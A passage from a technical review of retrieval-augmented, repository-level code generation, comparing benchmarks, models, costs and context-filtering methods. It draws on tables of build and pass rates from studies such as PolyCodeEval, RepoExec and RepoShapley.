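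ACTOR redoes only the flagged token. If the model had begun the call with `Pricing` and the classifiers had flagged the next token instead, the right code would arrive too late to correct `Pricing`. The search also relies on embeddings, so it can miss a helper that doesn't resemble the task or the code so far.

With a DeepSeek-Coder model of 1.3 billion weights, ACTOR solved 20.0% of CoderEval's 230 Python functions on a first attempt. When the researchers turned off the searches during writing, it solved 17.0%, or about seven fewer functions. ACTOR took 2.7 seconds per function, only slightly longer than a single search, because most tokens don't trigger a new one. The four models tested had at most 13 billion weights and date from 2023 or shortly before. Only the company that runs a closed commercial model could add ACTOR to it, because its classifiers need the model's internal state, which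 such services don't normally expose.

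## How much of the gap does retrieved context close?

In most recent tests, good retrieval removes between a quarter and a half of the failures of direct generation. Most of the gain comes from code that now compiles. Better retrieval won't fix all the remaining failures, because models often fail even when the prompt contains every helper they need.

The tests behind these figures mix standalone and dependent functions and mostly don't score the two separately. The figures therefore show how many failures retrieval removes, but not how far it narrows the gap between the two groups.

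### Three models on 2,324 functions

The largest comparison so far is the function-level part of PolyCodeEval, the October 2026 benchmark by Yang and colleagues. They took 58 open-source projects in Python, Java, Go, C++ and JavaScript and turned each function into a task if its body had at least three lines and did more than read or set a value. For each task they removed the body and kept the rest of the project. The average function is about 29 lines long.

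Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the description of each function from the developer's code. Three models then scored the descriptions, and the researchers corrected the ones with low scores. These descriptions are probably more precise than what a developer would type before writing the code, so all the results, with or without retrieval, may be somewhat high.

Yang and colleagues compared direct generation with three retrieval methods. RepoCoder and AlignCoder use the model's own drafts to search the project. Hierarchical context pruning (HCP) trims the project code before it goes into the prompt. They ran each method with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. In the table, "builds" is the build rate and "passes" is the full-pass rate, both as percentages of all 2,324 functions.

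| Method | GPT-5.4 builds | GPT-5.4 passes | Claude builds | Claude passes | DeepSeek builds | DeepSeek passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 63.5 | 48.8 | 54.7 | 40.4 | 71.9 | 50.7 |
| RepoCoder | 85.4 | 71.7 | 80.5 | 58.7 | 80.1 | 65.9 |
| HCP | 82.3 | 68.9 | 52.2 | 43.2 | 69.4 | 56.0 |
| AlignCoder | 68.2 | 50.3 | 69.2 | 59.4 | 50.6 | 36.7 |

Without project code, GPT-5.4 failed on 51.2% of the functions. RepoCoder reduced those failures by 45%, raising the model's full-pass rate by 22.9 points. HCP reduced them by 39% and AlignCoder by 3%, though AlignCoder's effect was too small to distinguish from chance. RepoCoder reduced failures by 31% for both Claude and DeepSeek.

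No method was best for every model. RepoCoder, the oldest and simplest of the three, performed best with GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, but AlignCoder was slightly ahead with Claude. DeepSeek did much worse with AlignCoder than with no retrieval.

Nearly all of GPT-5.4's gain came from more of its functions building. The share that didn't build fell from 36.5% under direct generation to 14.6% with RepoCoder, while the share that built but failed at least one test (the build rate minus the full-pass rate) hardly changed, from 14.7% to 13.7%. This is what one would expect if missing names and types were the main obstacle. Claude's build rate rose by 25.8 points with RepoCoder, but its full-pass rate rose by only 18.3, so some of the functions that now built were still wrong.

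Le-Anh and colleagues saw a similar shift when they sorted the Python errors of a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B. With their retrieval system, HYDRA, the model made far fewer calls that used nonexistent names or the wrong types, and more of its functions ran to the end and returned a wrong answer.

### Java doubled and Python stood still

The overall figures hide large differences between languages. These are GPT-5.4's results with direct generation and with RepoCoder:

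| Language | Functions | Builds, direct | Builds, RepoCoder | Passes, direct | Passes, RepoCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 234 | 45.3% | 76.5% | 33.3% | 65.4% |
| C++ | 836 | 56.0% | 81.7% | 52.4% | 78.5% |
| Go | 464 | 62.7% | 95.5% | 46.6% | 72.2% |
| JavaScript | 538 | 79.9% | 91.1% | 55.0% | 77.3% |
| Python | 252 | 71.4% | 75.0% | 42.5% | 42.1% |

With retrieved context, the full-pass rate for Java almost doubled. When GPT-5.4 generated Java functions directly, without that context, more than half didn't build. This is similar to 2023, when nearly half of Copilot's answers on Java methods with external dependencies didn't compile. In Python, GPT-5.4 got one fewer function right with RepoCoder than without it.

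Python's lack of a compiler check probably doesn't explain GPT-5.4's result, since JavaScript has none either and gained 22 points. Retrieval can also help on Python. On the same 252 functions, RepoCoder raised Claude's full-pass rate from 26.2% to 35.7% and DeepSeek's from 28.2% to 32.5%. The Python functions come from only 13 projects, so a few unusual projects could account for GPT-5.4's result.

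The gaps elsewhere also depended on the model. In Go, RepoCoder raised Claude's build rate by almost 16 points but its full-pass rate by less than one point, from 53.7% to 54.5%. In C++, it more than doubled Claude's full-pass rate, from 29.1% to 62.9%.

C++ supplies 36% of the functions, so it has the most influence on the overall score, but weighting each language equally would change little. GPT-5.4's gain in full-pass rate would be 21 points (from 46.0% to 67.1%) instead of 23.

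### The price of the extra context

GPT-5.4 used 17.6 million tokens to write all the functions directly and 182.5 million with RepoCoder, about ten times as many. HCP used 5.5 times as many tokens as direct generation, and AlignCoder used 3.5 times as many. RepoCoder uses so many because it prompts the model for a complete answer more than once, each time with several pieces of project code.

RepoCoder raised the bill for GPT-5.4 from $46 to $370, or from 2 cents to 16 cents per function. It produced about 530 more correct functions than direct generation, at an extra cost of about 61 cents each. HCP got most of the same gain for a third of the additional money, or about 26 cents per extra correct function. RepoCoder cost more per extra correct function with the other two models, at about $1.50 with Claude and $1.70 with DeepSeek. These sums are small next to a developer's hourly pay, but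 they matter more for a completion tool that makes hundreds of suggestions a day, most of which the developer may ignore.

Token use also grows with project size. DyCoder, the system in *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph*, used about 13,000 tokens per function with Qwen3-Coder-30B on CoderEval but about 112,000 on DevEval, whose projects are larger.

A system can retrieve context much faster by searching without a language model, as HYDRA does. On RepoExec, HYDRA's search took 0.36 seconds per function on average, compared with 7.2 seconds for RepoCoder.

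### What the function's own file adds

The file around a function can help a model write it, even without any search. Yang and colleagues tested this on 1,891 functions from their benchmark, each written in two ways. In one, the model wrote the function alone from its description and signature. In the other, it wrote the whole file at once from a skeleton and a description of each missing function. The researchers then cut the function out of the generated file and tested it inside the developer's original project.

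With the file, GPT-5.4's full-pass rate rose from 50.1% to 55.0%, and Claude's from 40.2% to 51.6%. Neither gain is plausibly due to chance. The gains equal 10% of GPT-5.4's original failures and 19% of Claude's, so the file helped both models less than RepoCoder did.

The gain more likely comes from the signatures and descriptions of the neighbouring functions than from the related implementations in the file, which Yang and colleagues credit. They had removed the developer's implementations of all but trivial functions, so the only others the model could see were those it had just written. For `totalFor`, a whole-file prompt might mention a rounding method in `Invoice`, but it wouldn't contain `rateFor`.

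### Earlier tests in Python

PolyCodeEval's flat result for GPT-5.4 in Python is unusual. The table below gives first-attempt scores from two other comparisons, DyCoder's and HYDRA's, in which each team used its own retrieval system.

| Benchmark | System | Model | No project code | With retrieval | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoderEval (Python) | DyCoder | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24.4% | 49.5% | 33% |
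| | DyCoder | DeepSeek-v3.2 | 24.0% | 51.0% | 36% |
| | DyCoder | GPT-4o mini | 20.8% | 40.4% | 25% |
| DevEval | DyCoder | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 12.9% | 46.9% | 39% |
| | DyCoder | DeepSeek-v3.2 | 13.9% | 47.3% | 39% |
| | DyCoder | GPT-4o mini | 5.2% | 28.4% | 24% |
| | HYDRA | GPT-4.1 mini | 19.7% | 31.9% | 15% |
| RepoExec | HYDRA | GPT-4.1 mini | 21.6% | 43.6% | 28% |
| | HYDRA | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 13.3% | 23.3% | 12% |
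| | HYDRA | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 5.8% | 15.7% | 11% |

Researchers choose and tune their own systems, so these figures are probably favourable. But DyCoder's DevEval scores include the 209 functions that no method could pass in that set-up. Without those functions, DyCoder removed about 45% of Qwen3-Coder's and DeepSeek's failures.

Retrieval removed a smaller share of the weaker models' failures. On RepoExec, the same search removed 28% of GPT-4.1 mini's failures but 11% to 12% of the two small Qwen models' failures. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B's score nearly tripled, from 5.8% to 15.7%, but the model still failed on most tasks.

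RepoCoder performed best with GPT-5.4 in PolyCodeEval but made little difference in Le-Anh and colleagues' tests. With GPT-4.1 mini, it scored 22.2% on RepoExec, compared with 21.6% with no context. The two studies used different languages, models and set-ups, so I wouldn't treat either result as RepoCoder's typical effect.

### Clues that a new method wouldn't have

These benchmarks delete a function from finished software, so clues such as the callers discussed earlier may remain, and sometimes the function's tests do too.

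Ma, Koul and colleagues (2025) observed in *SpecAgent* that search methods could find the test cases used to score the answer, a problem they call *future context leakage*. They built a benchmark without this leakage and tested SpecAgent, a system that explores the project in the background before the developer asks for anything. For each file, it stores nine blocks of useful project code and three guesses at functions the developer might add next.

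Two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B, solved 9 to 11 percentage points more tasks with SpecAgent than with the strongest ordinary search, a relative gain of 48% to 58%. These figures imply that the models solved about a fifth of the tasks with ordinary search and a little under a third with SpecAgent. Both rates are well below most of the retrieval scores above, though the models and tasks differ.

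The DyCoder comparison avoids the worst of this problem. DyCoder notes that the published code of RepoScope, a rival method, left the target function's tests in the searchable project. The comparison hid the target function and blocked all the systems being compared from accessing test files, but the function's callers remained in the searchable project.

It isn't obvious that calling code should also be removed from the context. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers often write the high-level code first, so a call to the missing function already exists. In the billing project, for example, a developer might write the checkout code before `totalFor`. Liu and colleagues trained small models on pairs of functions and the code that calls them. On CoderEval, their model with 220 million weights solved 10.0% of the functions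 from the header alone and 21.2% when the prompt included calling code. CodeGen-350M, an ordinary model of similar size, solved 7.4% from the header alone and 8.8% with calling code.

Seeing the code that calls a method can double a model's score if the model has learned to use such code, but otherwise helps little. When a benchmark leaves callers in place, its retrieval scores are about right for top-down development, where developers write callers before the methods they call. The scores are probably too high for bottom-up development, where the callers don't exist yet, and no one seems to have measured by how much.

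### When the prompt contains every helper

Researchers can estimate what perfect retrieval would achieve by giving the model *oracle context*, a prompt that includes exactly the dependencies used in the developer's own solution. If a model still fails, the search for dependencies can't be at fault.

RepoExec is built this way. Hai, Nguyen and Bui (2024), in *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation*, collected 355 Python functions with good descriptions. For each one a program listed the functions, classes and variables that the developer's solution uses, and found their definitions in the project. In 22.8% of the problems, at least one dependency was in another file. They then offered the dependencies at three levels of detail:

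- The *full* context has the complete code of every dependency. The average prompt is 363 tokens long.
- The *medium* context has signatures and descriptions but no bodies, and averages 253 tokens.
- The *small* context has signatures only, and averages 180 tokens.

For `totalFor`, the small context would contain the signature of `rateFor` but nothing to show in what form it returns a rate.

Hai and colleagues tested 18 models. These are the first-attempt scores of five of them:

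| Model | Full | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34B-Python | 40.9% | 35.9% | 39.8% |
| CodeLlama-13B-Python | 38.7% | 33.0% | 35.7% |
| WizardCoder-Python-13B | 34.3% | 31.0% | 32.5% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 27.8% | 18.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 27.3% | 23.2% | 22.6% |

Signatures alone gave most of the benefit for half the tokens. Most models did worse when the prompt also contained descriptions. Hai and colleagues think this is because dependencies without bodies look just like the unfinished target function, so a model may take them as examples and leave its own function empty too. StarCoder2 left the function empty in more than 31% of its answers with the medium context.

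Even with all of the developer's dependencies in context, the strongest models got more than half of the functions wrong. DeepSeek-R1 solved 42.6%, DeepSeek-V3 42.0% and GPT-4o 37.1%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would surely do better. The ndonnx and numba-cuda experiments described earlier also suggest that access to the dependencies does not close the whole gap.

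Some of these failures may come from the tests. RepoExec has about 99 model-generated tests per function, and their expected results are what the developer's code returned. Adding tests for unusual cases lowered first-attempt scores by more than five points. The added tests catch sloppy answers, but they may also reject code that handles an unusual input sensibly when the description doesn't cover it.

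Other failures were mistakes that the models could correct. Hai and colleagues ran the tests, gave three models the error messages and let them try again up to three times. GPT-3.5 rose from 27.0% to 42.0% and WizardCoder from 34.4% to 42.5%, while CodeLlama-13B-Python stayed at 39.4%. The dependencies in the prompt didn't change, so GPT-3.5's extra correct answers came from the error messages. The gains are somewhat overstated, since the messages came from the same tests that scored the final answer.

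Finding more dependencies also soon stops helping much, as HYDRA's DevEval scores showed earlier. The same happened on RepoExec, where Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scored 13.3% without context, 20.8% with a BM25 search, and 22.0% with HYDRA's trained network, which found far more of the dependencies than BM25 did.

Oracle dependencies don't set the upper limit on what context can do, because RepoExec supplies only the code that the solution calls directly, with no examples of how the project uses it. Adding five similar pieces of project code to the dependencies raised the same Qwen model's score from 22.0% to 23.3%. In *SpecAgent*, Ma and colleagues define an ideal search more broadly. Their oracle agent reads the developer's solution and picks any project code that would help to write it, except code that copies or paraphrases the solution. A broader choice of context should raise the limit, but it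 won't help a model that misuses a helper even after reading its code.

### Code that passes without calling the helper

A test can't tell whether a function calls the project's helper or contains its own copy of it. Hai and colleagues therefore measure a second quantity, the *dependency invocation rate*, or DIR:

$$\text{DIR} = \frac{|D_g \cap D_s|}{|D_s|}$$

Here $D_s$ is the set of dependencies taken from the developer's solution and supplied in the prompt, and $D_g$ is the set of names in the generated code. Suppose `rateFor` is the only dependency supplied for `totalFor`. A model that hard-codes the tax rates in `totalFor` might pass every test, but its DIR is 0. If a model calls `rateFor` without the date, its code doesn't compile, but its DIR is 1 because DIR only measures whether the name appears.

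GPT-4o mini had a DIR of 74.8% but solved 30.3% of the problems, so it often used a helper and still got the function wrong. In one problem, the developer's solution returned a settings object's version number in lower case. A model found the right object but built a whole command from it and returned that instead.

Models can also ignore relevant code in the prompt and still pass the tests. One function, `maybe_future`, had to wrap a value in a `Future` object unless it already was one. The prompt included the project's own helper for creating such objects, `_create_future`, which also removes irrelevant entries from the debugging information. Two models created the object directly, and their answers passed all the tests but left those entries in.

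Rewording the prompts changed how much of the project a model used. When Hai and colleagues presented the same problems as explicit instructions to write a function, DeepSeek-V3's DIR fell from 80.4% to 62.6%. Its first-attempt score barely changed, from 42.0% to 41.7%, so test results alone would not have revealed the difference.

Fine-tuning can make models use a project's helpers more often without making their code much more correct. Hai and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 150,000 functions, most of them with their dependencies in the prompt. With the full context, the dependency invocation rate (DIR) rose by 7 to 13 points, but the first-attempt score rose by only 0.2 to 1.4 points. They report that, across models, higher DIR goes with more correct code, but the fine-tuning results suggest that using the project's helpers is a separate habit that models have to learn.

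Missing context causes some of the duplication. In one case from Le-Anh and colleagues, a function had to check whether a string was a valid web address, and the project already had a helper, `is_full_string`, that did part of the check. An ordinary search missed the helper, so the model wrote its own check and got it wrong. HYDRA found the helper, and the model called it.

Agents can look for helpers themselves, but they seem to look less as a job goes on. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma and colleagues gave agents chains of five tasks in the same Python library. In the first task, the agents read an average of 83.6% of the library functions that the reference solution calls. By the fifth, they read 35.4%. Combinations of model and tools that viewed at least 900 lines per task found 47% to 61% of the relevant functions, while those that viewed fewer than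 700 found 35% to 42%.

The agents kept rereading the functions they had written, but the share they reused fell from 83.9% to 69.1% over the chain, even though the task description listed these functions and encouraged the agents to use them. Ma and colleagues also gave the agents the complete source of their earlier functions, which worked about as well as giving them no record.

The share of chains with duplicated logic, which rose from 13.8% to 50.8% as reported earlier, is cumulative, so a chain stays counted after its first duplicate. If each task independently carried the same 13.8% risk, about 52% of the chains would contain a duplicate after five tasks. The agents may therefore not have become more careless over time.

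Ma and colleagues probably undercount the copies. They count one only when the new code doesn't call an existing function but does call at least 80% of the functions it calls, and they ignore functions that make fewer than three such calls. They would therefore miss a copy of a short helper like `rateFor`, which may only look up a number in a table.

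## When does added context fail to help, or do harm?

Retrieved code can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In the tests described so far, RepoCoder's second search broke some calls that the first round had got right, and DeepSeek-V4 Pro solved fewer functions with AlignCoder's retrieval than with no project code. Sometimes retrieval makes no difference, as with GPT-5.4 and RepoCoder in Python. These failures may occur because the retrieved code is outdated or irrelevant, or because there is too much of it.

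### Project code that is out of date

Suppose `rateFor` once took only a region, and the team added the date last week. An index built before the change still holds the old version, as does any copy pasted into a chat before then. A model that reads the old version will probably write `TaxRules.rateFor(order.region())`, without the date.

Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, built a test from real changes of this kind. They searched the history of five Python libraries (click, flask, httpx, requests and rich) for changes to helpers' parameters and kept 17. For each change, a model had to fill in a small wrapper function that calls the helper. The prompt contained the helper's current code, its code from just before the change, both, or neither, with nothing to show which version was current. For each of two models, the table shows how many answers out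 of 17 matched each version of the call. The remaining answers matched neither.

| Helper code in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B: current call | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B: old call | GPT-4.1 mini: current call | GPT-4.1 mini: old call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 17 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Old version | 0 | 15 | 1 | 13 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In 22 of the 28 answers that copied the old call, the model left out a parameter the team had since added, as in the tax example.

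The 15 and 13 are close to the worst case, because the task told the model to call "the repository helper shown in the retrieved context" and nothing showed a model given only the old version that it was outdated. The old code barely changed the number of correct answers, because there were almost none to lose. With no project code, each model got one of 17 right. With the old version, Qwen got none right and GPT-4.1 mini still got one. The old code mainly changed the kind of mistake, from calls to things that never existed to calls that used to be correct, which look more convincing to a reviewer.

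An index that keeps the old version alongside the new one is probably the more common problem. With both versions in the prompt, Qwen copied the old call in 4 of 17 cases and GPT-4.1 mini in 5, whichever version came first. Random choice would have produced the old call about half the time, so something else in the prompt, perhaps the wrapper's own parameters, must have helped the models choose the current version.

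The study is small, and the researchers dropped two of its 19 cases because Qwen failed them even with the current code. On all 19, Qwen copied the old call 15 times. The researchers scored answers by matching patterns in the text and didn't run the code. They changed only helpers' parameters, so the test doesn't cover a helper that keeps its signature but changes its meaning. For example, if `rateFor` began to return 20 instead of 0.2, old examples of its use would still compile.

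In earlier trials by the same team, strong models ignored misleading snippets when the task specified the required version. Weng and colleagues suggest that marking each retrieved snippet with its date or commit might therefore help, but they didn't test this.

### Code that changes nothing, or misleads

Most retrieved code has no effect on the answer. *Repoformer* (Wu, Ahmad et al., 2024) tested four models on 455 Python functions from RepoEval, the benchmark that accompanied RepoCoder. Each model filled in every function twice, once with only the surrounding file and once with retrieved code from other files as well.

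| Model | Passed, file only | Passed, with retrieval | Fixed by retrieval | No change | Broken by retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 16B | 23.7% | 24.2% | 25 | 407 | 23 |
| CodeGen 2B | 30.6% | 32.5% | 37 | 400 | 18 |
| StarCoder 16B | 34.7% | 42.9% | 53 | 386 | 16 |
| StarCoderBase 1B | 22.2% | 25.7% | 32 | 407 | 16 |

Retrieval left the result unchanged for 85% to 89% of the functions and broke 4% to 5%. Wu and colleagues' own summary differs, saying that retrieval helps in a fifth of cases or fewer, changes nothing in more than 60%, and harms in about a fifth. Those shares fit their other task, completing calls to project code, where they scored answers by *edit similarity*, the share of characters that an answer has in common with the developer's version. By that measure, a renamed variable counts as harm. Harm is much rarer when whole functions are scored by whether they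 pass their tests.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion*, looked at individual pieces of retrieved code. They took the ten best matches for each call in RepoEval and measured how much each piece, added alone, changed the probability that a small model gives to the developer's own code:

$$S(c)=\frac{L(Y\mid C,c)-L(Y\mid C)}{|L(Y\mid C)|}$$

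$L$ is the logarithm of that probability, $Y$ is the developer's code, $C$ is the unfinished file and $c$ is the retrieved piece. (The paper prints the denominator without the absolute value, which would reverse the sign of $S$ because these logarithms are negative.) A piece counts as helpful if $S$ is above 10% and harmful if $S$ is below −5%.

Only 15% of the pieces of added context helped. Another 5.6% did harm, and 19.8% of the tasks had at least one harmful piece. With all ten pieces in the prompt, StarCoderBase-3B reproduced 47.3% of the developers' calls exactly. Removing the harmful pieces raised this to 50.0%, while removing the neutral ones barely changed it (47.0%). At this prompt length, the neutral pieces used up tokens but didn't reduce accuracy.

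Code that resembles the answer can be among the harmful kind. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?*, tested combinations of three ingredients: the code above the function in its own file, the helpers that the developer's solution calls, and the five pieces of project code most similar to that solution. A real search tool couldn't use the solution as its query, so the similar code was better than a tool would normally find. These are first-attempt scores:

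| Project code in the prompt | GPT-4o mini, CoderEval | GPT-4o mini, RepoExec | Gemini 1.5 Flash, CoderEval | Gemini 1.5 Flash, RepoExec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.26% | 16.62% | 17.39% | 16.90% |
| Same file | 30.43% | 29.01% | 23.04% | 30.99% |
| Same file and similar code | 14.35% | 22.53% | 13.91% | 24.22% |
| Same file and called helpers | 36.52% | 37.75% | 25.22% | 38.59% |
| All three | 19.57% | 29.86% | 22.17% | 32.67% |

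Adding similar code lowered the score in every comparison in this table. On CoderEval, it lowered the score by more than the file had raised it. Gu and colleagues think that a project often contains no function that does the same job, so the closest match misleads the model.

The DyCoder experiments found the opposite on CoderEval's Python functions, where adding only similar functions raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score by 17 points. The two studies used different models, and DyCoder adds whole functions while Gu and colleagues used RepoCoder's sliding windows. Whole functions also did better in the HYDRA tests, so the way the code is split probably explains part of the disagreement, but neither the DyCoder team nor Gu and colleagues tested this.

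Retrieved code that is close to what is needed can still mislead a model, as an example in *RepoShapley* (Huo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows. A function that reads log files had already worked out the time of an event, and the missing line only had to record it by calling `add_event_end`. The search returned ten pieces of code, several of them about converting times. With all ten in the prompt, the model wrote another time converter and never recorded the event.

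### Too much code

Searches by shared words or embeddings missed nearly half of the needed dependencies in the HYDRA tests, and every filter risks discarding a helper the method needs. The alternative is to put the whole project in the prompt. Several models now accept about a million tokens, which is enough for many projects. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) lists the question of when long prompts make retrieval unnecessary as an open problem.

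Putting a whole project in the prompt can be expensive. GPT-5.4 cost about $2 per million tokens in the PolyCodeEval tests, so a prompt containing an average project would cost a little over $2 per request, compared with 16 cents per function for RepoCoder. Discounts for repeated text would lower the cost of whole-project prompts.

Added context can also affect accuracy. *LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on prompts of 32,000 to a million tokens. In the bug-fixing half, the prompt contains the files that the real fix changed, padded to the target length with random files from the same project. A fix counts only if all tests pass. In the other half, the model reads an entire project and answers a multiple-choice question about it.

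| Task and model | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 19% | 15% | 3% | – | – |
| Bugs fixed: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 25% | 22% | 24% | 12% | 7% |
| Bugs fixed: GPT-4o | 11% | 6% | 5% | – | – | – |
| Questions answered: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 71% | 72% | 68% | 68% | 70% |
| Questions answered: GPT-4.1 | 73% | 74% | 78% | 72% | 79% | 80% |

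In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026), every bug-fixing prompt contained all the code needed for the fix, but the models still fixed far fewer bugs when the prompts were longest. Question-answering scores held up much better, and GPT-4.1's improved. Finding a fact in a long prompt seems to be easier than writing exact code from it, and a method like `totalFor` requires both. The paper interprets the uneven question-answering scores as a sign that finding the relevant code is still hard too.

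Each length was tested on a different set of 100 bugs from different projects, so some of the differences between columns may come from harder bugs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fall to 3% may be partly because some prompts didn't fit. The paper gives the model a limit of 256,000 tokens, but Anthropic sold it with a limit of 200,000. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest of the three bug-fixers in the table, kept its accuracy up to 256,000 tokens, and current models may well stay accurate on longer prompts.

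Small models lose accuracy at much shorter lengths. *MRCoder* (Wang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) varied how many functions and classes a BM25 search adds to the prompt. Three come to about 1,700 tokens, and ten to about 7,000.

| Benchmark and model | 0 pieces | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoderEval: Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 24.4% | 31.7% | 37.0% | 35.2% | 33.5% |
| CoderEval: DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 25.2% | 31.3% | 30.0% | 28.3% | 23.9% |
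| DevEval: Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 13.0% | 15.8% | 15.9% | 15.0% | 15.3% |
| DevEval: DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 13.4% | 24.1% | 23.2% | 24.5% | 23.5% |

On CoderEval, DeepSeek-Coder scored slightly lower with ten pieces of added context than with none. On DevEval, the scores barely changed after the third piece. Each further piece is a poorer match than the last, so this experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of irrelevance. The distinction hardly matters to someone thinking of pasting in a whole project, because nearly all of a project is irrelevant to any one method.

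Li and colleagues report a similar result in RealBench, where models build entire projects. On the larger projects, retrieval did worse than writing one module at a time. They suggest long inputs as a possible reason.

### How filters choose what to keep

Repoformer decides whether to search the project before completing code. Wu and colleagues had a model complete code with and without retrieved code, recorded when retrieval helped, and trained the model to predict this from the unfinished file. With 16 billion weights, Repoformer solved 44.2% of RepoEval's functions, compared with 42.9% for a StarCoder model of the same size that always searched. The gain in speed was clearer. When completing calls, a version with one billion weights searched 61% of the time, took 28% less time than when it always searched, and was slightly more accurate.

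CodeFilter, which Li, Liu and colleagues built on their labels, evaluates each retrieved piece separately. It cut the retrieved part of the prompt by more than 80% and raised exact matches by an average of about 3%.

Judging pieces separately can go wrong when two of them are useful only together. Suppose that the signature of `rateFor` improves the model's chances by 0.1, and a comment saying that rates are fractions improves them by 0 on its own, but the two together improve them by 0.5. A filter that scores each piece alone would drop the comment. RepoShapley borrows a remedy from game theory, the *Shapley value*, which averages what a piece adds over every set of the other pieces:

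$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$D$ is the set of $K$ retrieved pieces and $v(S)$ is the improvement from the set $S$. The signature's score is (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3 and the comment's is (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.2, so both stay.

Ten pieces have 1,024 possible subsets, too many to run through a model for each training example, so Huo and colleagues estimate $v$ from the effect of each piece alone. This brings back much of the original problem, because the comment has no effect alone. To compensate, they have the model write the code with each set on a shortlist and keep the set that works best. Without this check, the smallest model's exact matches on single lines fell from 61.3% to 38.5%, lower than with all ten pieces. The check needs the code the developer wrote, which isn't available in actual use, so a second model learns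 to imitate the choices.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Knowledge Density via Hierarchical Context Pruning for Retrieval-Augmented Repository-Level Code Completion*, target repetition. If `Quote` and five other classes each have a nearly identical `totalFor`, a search may return all six and leave no room for `rateFor`. Their system, SaraCoder, prunes in four stages:

1. It keeps the quarter of the candidates closest in meaning to the unfinished code.
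2. It deletes exact duplicates.
3. It ranks the rest by a mix of shared text and similar structure.
4. It picks pieces one at a time and marks down any that resemble a piece it has already picked.

SaraCoder uses the freed tokens for definitions that the code seems to need from other files. In the reported results, its completions match the developers' code more closely than RepoCoder's do, without a longer prompt.

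Like RepoCoder, MRCoder writes drafts, but it uses them to filter the retrieved code instead of searching again. It splits the retrieved pieces into groups of four, and a small model writes one draft from each group. MRCoder keeps the pieces that share calls with their group's draft, plus the closest match in each group, and a larger model writes the final answer. With ten pieces, this halved the retrieved tokens and raised DeepSeek-Coder's score on CoderEval from 23.9% to 36.5%. The paper reports this as a 52.7% improvement, but plain retrieval did worst with ten pieces. When each method uses its best number of pieces, the gain is 5.2 points for DeepSeek-Coder (31.3% to 36.5%) and 3.0 for Qwen2.5-Coder (37.0% to 40.0%), or 12 and 7 functions out of 230.

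### Do the gains hold across models?

Huo and colleagues tested RepoShapley's filter with stronger models on RepoEval. The table gives the share of answers that exactly match the developer's code when the model gets all ten retrieved pieces and when it gets the filtered set.

| Model | Single lines, all ten | Single lines, filtered | Project calls, all ten | Project calls, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
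| StarCoderBase-7B | 58.3% | 65.8% | 50.4% | 58.8% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 61.4% | 68.9% | 49.8% | 57.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.9% | 68.8% | 51.6% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 63.4% | 69.5% | 54.7% | 59.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 65.9% | 70.0% | 55.3% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 70.4% | 55.9% | 60.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68.2% | 71.1% | 57.6% | 61.7% |

Every model gained, but the stronger ones gained less. On single lines, the gain shrank from 7.6 points for StarCoderBase to 2.9 for Claude Opus 4.1. The first two rows exaggerate the trend because the fine-tuned filter model also wrote the code there, so its extra training counts towards the gain. But the gain still fell by half from DeepSeek-R1 to Claude Opus 4.1, where the filter only chose the context. Stronger models are probably better at ignoring a bad piece of context on their own. Huo and colleagues also found that in about 8% of RepoEval's tasks,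 the filter did worse than keeping all the context.

These figures need some caution because another table in the paper, which compares RepoShapley with CodeFilter on five models and eleven measures, shows a gain of exactly 5.57 points in 10 of the 55 comparisons. That many identical gains across different models and tasks would be a strange coincidence.

Repoformer's gains did not carry over to other models. When Wang and colleagues reran it with Qwen2.5-Coder, it scored 29.6% to 31.3% on CoderEval, below plain retrieval at almost every length. On DevEval it scored about 13%, the same as with no project code at all. Repoformer was trained to decide when to search based on where a StarCoder model succeeded and failed, and it seems to have withheld code that Qwen could have used. A rival team ran this comparison, but the original paper also found little improvement in the code GPT-3.5 generated.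 Repoformer saved 18% to 28% of the time there, but raised similarity to the developers' code by less than one point.

HCP, the pruning method in the PolyCodeEval tests, also solved fewer functions than unpruned RepoCoder with all three models, but it cost far less with GPT-5.4. With strong models, lower cost may be a better reason to prune than accuracy.

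## Can invalid calls be ruled out while the code is being written?

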